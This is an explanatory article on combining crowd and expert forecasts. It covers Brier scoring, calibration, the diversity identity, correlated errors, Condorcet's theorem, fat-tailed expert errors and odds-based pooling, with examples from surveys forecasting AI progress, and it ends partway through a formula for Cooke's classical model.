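# Combining forecasts from crowds and experts: wide polling and structured discussion

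## What are combined forecasts, and how are they scored?

A combined forecast turns several people's judgements about one event or quantity into a single answer, a step forecasters call aggregation. It matters most when forecasts must rely on opinion instead of data, as with new technologies or the risk of a war, because equally competent people tend to disagree on such questions. There are two ways to gather the judgements. In a wide poll, many people answer without consulting one another, and a formula combines their answers, often by taking the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. In a structured exchange, a smaller group see one another's estimates and reasons under fixed rules and then revise their own estimates.

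Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on a repeated survey called LEAP. For example, respondents gave a probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems, then unsolved, as the most important in mathematics.

One way to combine forecasts is to ask many people the question separately, then report the median and spread of their probabilities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of roughly this kind, taken in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 highly accurate forecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert said 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

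Ten experts could instead discuss the same question in a room. Ten answers are too few to show how opinion varies across a profession, but the expert who said 30% can ask the expert who said 81% what "substantially assist" covers, and may learn of a result they had missed. The group ends with ten revised probabilities or one agreed figure, and some idea of which points the answer depended on. Its forecasts may also have moved toward the opinion of whoever talked most.

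### Probabilities, ranges and resolved questions

Forecasters answer the mathematics question with a probability, because the event either happens by the date or does not. Many other questions about AI concern an amount. LEAP's respondents forecast what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each gave a quantile forecast, which here consisted of a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. A forecaster who gives 9% as the 25th percentile thinks there is a one in four chance that the true figure will be lower. The typical expert answered 18%, with a range from 9% to 28%.

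A range like that shows how unsure the typical expert was, not how much the experts disagreed. Their disagreement shows in the spread of their medians, the middle half of which ran from 9% to 30%. The two ranges are similar here, but they can differ greatly, since very confident experts can disagree widely and very unsure experts can all give the same median. Murphy and colleagues measure both uncertainty and disagreement by pooling every expert's distribution into one. The variance of the pooled distribution equals the average of the individual variances (uncertainty) plus the variance of the individual means (disagreement). For work hours in 2030, uncertainty made up 53% of the total and disagreement 47%. Across all the questions with ranges, the split was close to even.

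Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that the outcome is known. Each question needs a rule, written in advance, for what will count as the answer, and small differences between rules matter a good deal. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting website, required an AI system "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters put the median date at December 2035, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after August 2045. A proof that a mathematician found with heavy help from AI could settle LEAP's question as a yes and leave the Metaculus question open, so the two sets of forecasts do not really contradict or support each other. Respondents also misread rules. Murphy and colleagues show respondents the rules before they answer, but still had to drop a question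 about AI in school lessons because too many people had misunderstood it.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for probability forecasts comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", which meant forecasting whatever the scoring scheme favoured and not what they thought would happen. In the form now common, the score is

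Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

where p is the forecast probability, x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the sum runs over n questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Squaring the error removes the incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting 100% gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse, and reporting 60% also gives 0.20. Someone who believes q and reports p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term depends on how uncertain the event is, and the choice of report doesn't affect it. The first term is zero only when the report is honest, so honesty gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

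A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 1. Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved before they are compared with modern ones. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, built a test for AI forecasters and also put questions from it to people. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, the public's median forecast scored about 0.145 and that of proven forecasters 0.111. The gap is larger than it sounds, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.145 by being about 82% sure of every answer, but would need to be about 87% sure to average 0.111. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, since anyone can get a low score by sticking to easy ones.

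Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the occasions on which a calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event should follow on about 70%. Brier checked this for 85 forecasts of rain:

| Forecast chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

The forecasters had some skill, because it rained more often when they gave higher probabilities. But they greatly overestimated the chance of rain. When they were nearly sure of it, it stayed dry half the time. This error is fairly harmless, since a reader who has seen the table can correct for it.

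Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful, though. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Forecasting 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21 on the modern scale, without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.095, because they gave a 90% chance of rain on some occasions and 10% on others, and were mostly right about which was which.

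Ranges can be checked in a similar way. If a forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles are well calibrated, about half of the true values should fall between them. A proper score for each percentile penalizes a miss in proportion to its size, but at a different rate on each side. With a 75th percentile of 28%, a true figure of 38% gives a penalty of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, while a true figure of 18% gives only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The penalty is larger when the true figure is higher than the forecast because the forecaster was supposed to name a value that the truth would probably fall below.

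### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Surveys about AI usually go to some mix of three groups, which differ in more than knowledge. One group is domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. LEAP's 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers found them mainly through citations, conference papers and employers, and did not require them to show any skill at prediction.

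Superforecasters, by contrast, qualify through their forecasting accuracy and need no background in AI. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. LEAP has 60 of them.

The public means people who were not selected for expertise or accuracy, though they are seldom a random sample. LEAP's public group of about 1,400 comes largely from a pool of people who had engaged unusually well with earlier studies, and the researchers weight their answers to match the US population on traits such as age, income and party. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29, so differences in accuracy between the groups may partly reflect time spent.

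### An ox and a think tank

Researchers have worried about who is in the crowd since the subject began. In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards on which the guesses were written and analysed the 787 legible ones in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907). The median guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true weight of 1,198 pounds, and half the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds.

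More than a century later, Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found small errors in the published figures. The median was 1,208 and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean of all the guesses was also 1,197, and only one competitor had guessed that weight exactly. But a single success cannot show how often averaging works, or that the mean is a better choice than the median.

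It is unclear whether the competitors were mostly experts. Galton thought of them as something like an electorate. *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* (Perry-Coste, 1907) argued that their guesses reflected expert judgment. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were too wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. He suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

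Structured exchange began in military planning. Heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* recounts how Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, asked seven experts to estimate how many atomic bombs an attack on the United States would take. Their procedure became the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds. Dalkey's *Delphi* (1967) describes three problems with ordinary committees. The member who talks most tends to sway the result, although talking a lot has no significant correlation with competence. Irrelevant material gets in the way, and the pressure to agree encourages compromise.

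RAND soon applied the method to technology in general. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) collected forecasts from 82 respondents on six panels, with subjects from population to space travel. The panel on automation had to estimate when a machine would be able to comprehend a standard IQ test and score above 150. The questionnaire defined "comprehend" as answering questions printed in English, which was a reasonable attempt at a resolution rule. The study's picture of the year 2000 included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which did not exist by then.

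### What a group forecast is for

People want different things from a group forecast, and a method that provides one may do badly on another. Sometimes they only need an accurate number. An electricity company deciding how much capacity to build for AI will care little about who supplied the forecast or how they argued, as long as the same source's earlier forecasts scored well.

A legislator may find it more useful to see how experts disagree than to see a single figure. Experts put the mathematics question at 60%, but a quarter of them were at 30% or below and another quarter at 81% or above, so the 60% alone would poorly prepare a legislator to meet them. This information is lost when a committee talks until it agrees on one figure. The Delphi method was meant to keep it. Dalkey made no particular attempt at unanimity and regarded a spread of opinion in the final round as normal. However,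 Murphy and colleagues warn that their pooled distribution, which preserves everyone's spread, is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine the answers, because blending well-calibrated forecasts this way can produce a badly calibrated one.

Unlike a bare percentage, a forecaster's reasons help readers tell what news should change the forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster was asked about driverless cars and compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. Capabilities grow quickly, but companies put them to use slowly because they have to go from city to city and deal with one regulation after another. A reader who knows this can tell that a single national rule for driverless cars, for example, should change the forecast. Dalkey thought Delphi was especially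 good at bringing out the rough models behind people's opinions, and one exercise on strategic bombing produced the outline of a model that RAND later developed in detail.

Wide polls can also gather reasons. LEAP's respondents wrote 1.7 million words of them in three rounds. But a respondent who answers alone never has to answer objections, and there is no equivalent of the Brier score for arguments. Murphy and colleagues give prizes for the best written reasons. People and language models judge them together, using criteria that the researchers keep secret so that respondents can't write to please the judges.

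## Why does an average of many forecasts beat most of its members?

Averaging is the simplest way to combine the answers to a wide poll, and the average is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, tested this on 15,455 sets of forecasts from a quarterly survey of professional economists in the United States. The survey covers figures such as unemployment and inflation and has about 35 respondents at a time. The mean forecast beat a majority of the economists in 67% of cases. It beat all of them in only 1.5%, so Galton's ox, whose weight the mean guess matched exactly, was a very unusual success.

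Part of the crowd's advantage follows from arithmetic and holds for any set of guesses. The size of the advantage depends on how much the forecasters' mistakes differ.

### The diversity identity

Suppose the truth is 50 and three people guess 40, 55 and 70. Their mean is 55, which has a squared error of 25. Individually, their squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, an average of 175. The crowd's error is smaller by 150, and 150 is also the variance of the guesses, the average squared distance from their mean: (225 + 0 + 225)/3. The same relation holds for any guesses and any truth:

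crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Let g be one person's guess, m the mean of all the guesses and T the truth. The person's error splits into two parts, g − T = (g − m) + (m − T). Squaring it gives (g − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(g − m)(m − T). When we average over everyone, the last term disappears because the guesses above the mean balance those below it. The average squared error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error, and rearranging gives the identity.

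The variance of the forecasts is never negative, so the squared error of their mean can never exceed the average squared error of the individual forecasts. This holds even if the forecasters are unskilled, dishonest or influenced by one another. But the mean can still be less accurate than most of the forecasts. If the truth is 50 and the forecasts are 49, 50, 51, 52 and 98, the mean is 60, and four of the five forecasts are closer to the truth.

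The median has a different guarantee. It is always at least as close to the truth as half the members are. If the truth lies above the median, for example, everyone who guessed below the median is further away. But the median's squared error can be larger than the average of the members' squared errors. With guesses of 0, 0 and 10 and a truth of 10, the median's squared error is 100, while the members' average is about 67.

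Under the identity, more varied guesses can still produce a larger crowd error because, as Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out, nobody can change the spread of the guesses while holding the individual errors fixed. If the guess of 70 in the first example had been 85, the variance would have risen from 150 to 350, the average individual error from 175 to 450, and the crowd's squared error from 25 to 100.

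The identity also applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error. If three people give 60%, 80% and 90% to an event that then happens, their scores average 0.070, while their mean forecast of about 77% scores 0.054.

### Guesses on opposite sides of the truth

*Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) reports a series of experiments in which many people expected the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge. This is true if accuracy is measured as distance from the truth and both judges err in the same direction. For example, if the truth is 50 and the guesses are 55 and 70, the errors are 5 and 20, which average 12.5, and the mean guess of 62.5 is also off by 12.5.

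If the true value is 50, guesses of 40 and 70 are off by 10 and 20, an average error of 15. Their mean, 55, is off by only 5, because the two errors partly cancel. Larrick and Soll say that guesses "bracket" the truth when they fall on either side of it. Averaging never does worse than the average judge, and it does better whenever the guesses bracket the truth. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, the mistaken belief that averaging only matches the average judge was less common when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see.

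Probabilities for a single event can't bracket the outcome, because it is either 0 or 1. Every forecast errs in the same direction, so the mean forecast's absolute error equals the average absolute error of its members. The mean still has a better Brier score than the average member because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, and averaging moderates the most confidently wrong forecasts.

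### When forecasters make the same mistakes

The identity requires the true answer, so it can only explain a crowd's success afterwards. Someone planning a poll would rather know in advance how much another hundred respondents will help. Suppose that each forecaster's errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance σ², and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The mean of n forecasts then has an error variance of

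σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The formula follows from the variance of the summed errors, which contains n terms of σ², one for each forecaster, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of different forecasters. Dividing this variance by n² gives the variance of the mean error. As the crowd grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero, but ρ does not change.

For a single forecaster who is typically off by 10, the typical error of the mean (the square root of its variance) works out as follows:

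| Number of forecasters | No correlation | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten people to a thousand lowers the typical error only from about 6.1 to 5.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described the same effect by equating a set of dependent sources with a smaller set of independent ones. Under the formula above, n forecasters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no crowd with that correlation, however large, is equivalent to more than 3.3.

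*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies this to panels that judge job candidates or research papers. Averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Chance variation from one judgment to the next still averages away, so the panel's verdicts are steadier than one member's but almost as biased.

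The economists' errors seem to have been mostly shared. A randomly chosen economist was off by about 22% on average, and the mean forecast by 20%. If 35 economists had made unbiased, independent errors, averaging should have cut the error to about a sixth, or roughly 4%. This comparison is rough because a few contests with enormous errors raise both averages, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain. Shared errors are also to be expected, since a recession that nobody saw coming makes all the growth forecasts too high at once.

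Siqueira Neto and Fontanari also reject the popular explanation that individual errors scatter evenly around the truth and cancel. They reasoned that, if so, crowds with lopsided guesses should do worse, but they found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.03). This test is weaker than they suggest, because guesses can scatter symmetrically around the wrong number. The small gap between 22% and 20% is better evidence for their view.

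#### Shared bias

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone leans in the same direction by an amount b, the expected squared error of the mean becomes

b² + σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and no crowd size reduces b². With a shared bias of 8 and no correlation in the remaining errors, a thousand forecasters are still typically off by 8. If a profession consistently underestimates how fast a technology will improve, polling more of its members only measures their mistake more precisely.

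Shared bias and correlated error look the same on a single question, but a bias repeats across questions. A reader with enough resolved questions can spot it and correct for it, as with Brier's forecasters, who predicted too much rain. Correlated error that makes forecasts too high on one question and too low on the next leaves no such pattern to correct.

Keeping respondents apart doesn't make their errors independent. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people who never speak to each other can still have the same evidence, use the same concepts and methods, or even sit in the same hot or noisy room. Many respondents to a wide poll on AI, for example, will have read about the same benchmark results, even if they have never met.

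#### Choosing whom to add

The best person to add to a crowd may therefore not be the most accurate one available. If a forecaster is typically off by 10, averaging with an equally accurate partner who thinks similarly, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.9, reduces the typical error only to 9.7. Averaging instead with a partner who is typically off by 13 but makes unrelated errors reduces it to 8.2.

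Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, analyse crowds in general and find that averaging works best when members' errors are negatively correlated, so that one member tends to be too high when another is too low. They also find that averaging is hard to beat even when conditions are poor. They reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had manipulated betting information to bias people's predictions of sports results. The crowd was not particularly accurate, but it still did better than its individual members. Choosing the best member instead works reliably only if one knows for certain who that is.

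### Condorcet's jury theorem

Sometimes a group only has to say yes or no, and goes with the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when this should succeed. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options is correct, that every voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing it, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101.

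Adding two voters to an existing group shows why. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both vote against the majority. In that case, all the other original votes cancel out and one voter decides. The newcomers correct a wrong decision with probability (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability p(1 − p)², where p is each voter's chance of being right. The correction is more likely whenever p is above one half.

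When p is below one half, by the same argument, each added pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right, so the best jury is a single person. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2%.

Few people do worse than a coin flip across all the questions they face, but people who are usually right can still be mostly wrong about one kind of question, and they tend to be wrong about it together. Suppose that on 80% of questions the evidence points the right way, and each voter is right 70% of the time. On the other 20% the evidence misleads, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. A single voter is then right 62% of the time overall. The majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the crowd grows, because the majority gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong. Putting 0.62 into Condorcet's theorem would wrongly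 imply that a huge crowd almost never errs. Nobody can tell from the votes which questions are misleading, because the crowd splits about 70 to 30 on both kinds.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general version of Condorcet's theorem, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". Their version still requires the voters to be equally competent. A voter who is right 90% of the time does worse by joining two who are right 60% of the time, because if the three vote independently, their majority is right only 79% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann think their result gives deliberation and education a role that the original theorem leaves out.

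The theorem is also relevant to polls that report a median probability. A median above 50% means that at least half the respondents think the event more likely than not, so if their shared evidence is misleading, a larger sample makes the median more likely to fall on the wrong side of 50%.

### Wild guesses

Everything so far about quantities assumes that errors have a stable typical size. Cooke (2025) argues in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts' errors often have no such size. Cooke used 40 panels of at least ten experts each, which together made about 10,000 forecasts of 586 quantities from the experts' own fields. The true values were already known or became known later. For each quantity, an expert gave a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Cooke then measured how far the median was from the truth, as a percentage of the truth.

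These errors were fat-tailed, meaning that extremely large values turned up often enough to dominate the average. Heights have thin tails, so the average height in a sample soon settles as the sample grows. Damage from natural disasters has fat tails, and its average can stay steady for a long time until one catastrophe makes it jump. Cooke's running average of expert errors behaved like the average for disaster damage and showed no sign of settling.

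Larger panels did no better on this measure, and if anything their percentage errors were slightly larger. Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking one expert at random. Their medians fell on the same side of the truth much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, so they bracketed the truth less often than one might expect from a panel of ten or more.

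Agreement did not predict accuracy either. Cooke looked at whether experts' ranges caught or missed the truth on the same questions. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues were better calibrated on panels that were well calibrated overall, and worse calibrated on panels that were badly calibrated. Cooke calls this "hardly surprising", and it is nearly true by definition, since agreeing with an accurate majority means being accurate. But anyone who treats consensus as a reason for trust would need to know already which kind of panel they had. Disagreement may be a little more informative. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that economists' estimates were more spread out on harder forecasts.

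There are reasons not to take Cooke's figures too literally. Percentage error becomes very large when the true value is close to zero, and in one case the forecast and the truth differed by eight orders of magnitude. Cooke repeated the analysis without true values below 0.1, and the average still kept growing. The measure is also lopsided, since a forecast of zero is off by 100% while an overestimate can be off by any amount. The running average also mixes hundreds of different questions, and the panels were too small to test whether experts' guesses about a single question are fat-tailed, which would stop their average from settling.

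Averaging can go wrong. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the correct answer was 200.

The usual remedy is to take the median of the guesses. If the highest of 48 guesses goes from 2,000 to 10,000, the mean rises by 167 and the median doesn't move. When errors are independent, the median converges as the crowd grows, even if the tails are so fat that the mean never does. But the median doesn't correct shared error, so if most people guess too high, the median is too high as well. Using the median also makes little difference where wild guesses are rare. Among the economists, the median was closer than the mean in 50.4% of contests,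 although it avoided some very large misses.

Cooke and colleagues prefer to pool the experts' whole probability distributions and take the median of the pool. In the beef example, this median was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the average of the experts' medians typically missed by 1.46 times as much as the pooled median did, and weighting the experts by past performance improved the pool further. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that nobody should combine experts' single best guesses. When experts give distributions instead, adding more experts, and more varied ones, improves the panel's calibration.

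The objection therefore applies mainly to quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the cost of a data center or the number of years until some machine exists, where one respondent can answer 5 and another 500. It is much weaker for probabilities and for shares, such as the percentage of work hours that involve AI. A probability or share can't be off by more than 1, so the tails can't be fat and the average settles quickly as forecasts are added.

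Very small probabilities are a partial exception. If nine people put the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and one person puts it at 10%, the mean is about 1%, a hundred times the median. If the disaster doesn't happen, the two figures will get nearly the same Brier score, but the difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

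## Which formula should turn many forecasts into one?

The mean and the median are the simplest ways to combine forecasts, but some other common formulas can give an answer much closer to 0% or 100% than either. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 60%, 70% and 90%.

| Formula | Calculation | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (60 + 70 + 90)/3 | 73% |
| Median | the middle forecast | 70% |
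| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of (1.5 × 2.33 × 9) = odds of 3.16 | 76% |
| Extremized odds | 3.16² = odds of 9.97 | 91% |

The last two formulas use odds, meaning the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A forecast of 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, and dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, so 3.16/4.16 gives 76%. Extremizing moves the combined forecast further from 50% by raising the combined odds to a power. If G is the geometric mean of the odds and γ is the power,

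combined probability = G^γ / (1 + G^γ)

With γ = 1 the formula gives the plain geometric mean, and with γ = 2 it gives the 91% in the table.

Confident forecasts count for more on the odds scale. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while going from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.4. This helps if people save extreme numbers for occasions when they know something. But a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, so users have to cap extreme answers first. The formulas differ most, in relative terms, on rare events. In the earlier example of nine people who put the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and one who puts it at 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.02%, much closer to the median than to the mean of about 1%.

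In the first example, raising the forecast from 73% to 91% improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 82%, halfway between the two. Whether the true chance is that high depends on what the three people know.

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin example to show that the right combined forecast depends on whether the experts saw the same evidence. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one flip land heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on tomorrow's flip at 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 3/4 if they saw different flips, because the coin has then landed heads twice. The experts' reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both. Every kind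 of average gives 2/3, while extremizing with γ of about 1.6 gives 3/4.

Each expert in the second case has only part of the evidence, so stays closer to 50% than someone with all of it would. Averaging their forecasts keeps the caution of both, even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. *Aggregating predictions from experts*, a review by McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), describes a proof that a weighted average of calibrated forecast distributions is itself miscalibrated because it is too spread out.

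At the other extreme, the evidence may be entirely separate. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which situation makes each formula exactly right. Multiplying the odds is right for two calibrated forecasters who start from the same base rate and whose evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. The base rate is part of both forecasts, so the formula has to avoid counting it twice. For any number of forecasters, if b is the odds at the base rate and o₁, o₂ and so on are the forecasters' odds,

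combined odds = b × (o₁/b) × (o₂/b) × …

Each ratio measures how far one person's own evidence moved them from the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, b is 1 and the forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90% combine to odds of 31.5 to 1, or a probability of 97%. With a base rate of 80%, the same three forecasts combine to only 66%, because two of the three people had evidence that moved them below the base rate.

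The two coin-watchers don't meet the independence condition, even when they saw different flips, because both flips are evidence about the coin's bias, and even a biased coin can land either way tomorrow. Multiplying their odds gives 80%, but the right answer is 75%. If ten experts each saw a different flip and all ten were heads, the right answer would be 11/12, or 92%, while multiplying the odds would give 99.9%.

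Shared evidence makes the overshoot much worse. If ten people have read the same report and each forecasts 70%, together they know no more than one of them does, but multiplying their odds gives 99.98%. Forecasters of AI progress, many of whom follow the same benchmark results, are probably closer to this case than to ten separate flips.

Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean of odds is exactly right when forecasters repeat the same evidence, and that the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is right when each forecast applies to a different possible case. Suppose a bill is equally likely to pass or fail. One analyst gives an event a 90% chance if the bill passes, and another gives it a 60% chance if the bill fails. The overall chance is 75%, and extremizing would be a mistake because neither analyst has evidence that the other lacks.

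Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Squaring the odds lowers the forecast to 16%, although the forecasters evidently have some reason to think rain is more likely than usual. The forecast should move away from the base rate, not from 50%. Doubling its distance from 20%, measured in log odds, gives 42%. A base rate is easy to find for rain, but much harder to find for events that have never happened.

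*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) models forecasters who each hold part of the evidence. It finds that extremizing their combined forecast slightly, by pushing it away from 50%, is more likely to help than to harm except in trivial cases. The best size for the push depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

### Noise, bias and information in a forecasting tournament

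Tournament data can show how much each formula improves accuracy in practice, and why. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues analysed four years of forecasts from the geopolitical tournament that produced the first superforecasters. They used yes/no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months, and coded them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Participants worked alone or in teams, with or without training in probability, and the superforecasters had their own teams.

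Their Bias-Information-Noise model treats every event as the result of many signals, some pushing toward it and some against, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster picks up some of these signals along with irrelevant ones. Bias is a consistent tendency to set the total too high or too low. Information is how closely the forecaster's total moves with the true one (their covariance), and noise is the remaining variation in the forecaster's total. The researchers estimated all three from forecasts and outcomes. They treated each combined forecast as one more forecaster's and calculated how much of its gain in Brier score came from each of the three.

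For untrained people working alone, a month before the outcome, averaging forecasts improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Less noise improved it by about 0.07, while more bias and less information worsened it by about 0.02. The bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Someone whose best estimate is 95% can err much further downward than upward, so averaging noisy forecasts pulls the result toward 50%. Information is lost because averaging cancels out disagreement as if it were all noise, even when it comes from someone who knows something the others don't.

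Averaging on an unbounded scale removed most of this bias. Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, then averaged probits, which convert each probability into a position on a normal curve and behave much like the logarithm of the odds. The probit average left bias and information roughly unchanged and improved accuracy only by reducing noise. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before taking a plain average also reduced the bias, but nobody has a principled way to choose how many to drop.

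Two more elaborate methods improved all three components. One was a Bayesian formula that estimates how much of the disagreement is noise and how much reflects separate evidence, then usually extremizes the probit average. About half its gain came from less noise. It did as well as the probit average with only five forecasters and improved more than that average as the crowd grew. The other was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents means a forecast of 60%. The market gained more from information and reduced bias than the Bayesian formula did, and it improved accuracy more than any other method that needs no past results. That comparison is less certain than the rest because it uses only the second year, when people working alone formed a proper control group for the markets.

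The Bayesian formula's advantage disappeared when people had shared their information. In crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, it did worse than the probit average because it treated some of their remaining noise as separate evidence. Among superforecasters, the differences between the formulas were small and not statistically significant. Satopää and colleagues infer that superforecasters had already used most of the public information, so their remaining disagreement was nearly all noise.

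This suggests that the formula should depend on how the forecasts were made and how far off the outcome is. Extremizing suits a wide poll of people who work separately and read different things, while a simple average is enough for a group that has already shared its evidence. When the outcome was far off, few people had inside knowledge, and the Bayesian formula helped more by reducing bias than by merging information. For long-range questions, Satopää and colleagues recommend giving everyone a base rate first and then averaging their probits. None of their questions ran beyond six months, though, so applying this to forecasts for 2040 is an extrapolation.

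With enough resolved questions, you can estimate γ from the data instead of guessing it. Satopää and colleagues used a correction that could shift the probit average up or down and make it more or less extreme. They tested it on each question after fitting it to all the others. The correction did about as well as more complex versions that also gave extra weight to recent forecasts, or to people who had been accurate and updated often.

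### Weighting people by their record

In the tournament, weighting people by their accuracy added little once the average had been corrected. But the crowds usually had more than 50 members, which limits how much any one member can distort the result. Panels of experts on specialised risks are often much smaller. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies of such panels were statistically accurate.

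In Roger Cooke's classical model, the best-known method of weighting experts by their record, the experts first answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the true values, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

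Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. The statistic for accuracy is

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

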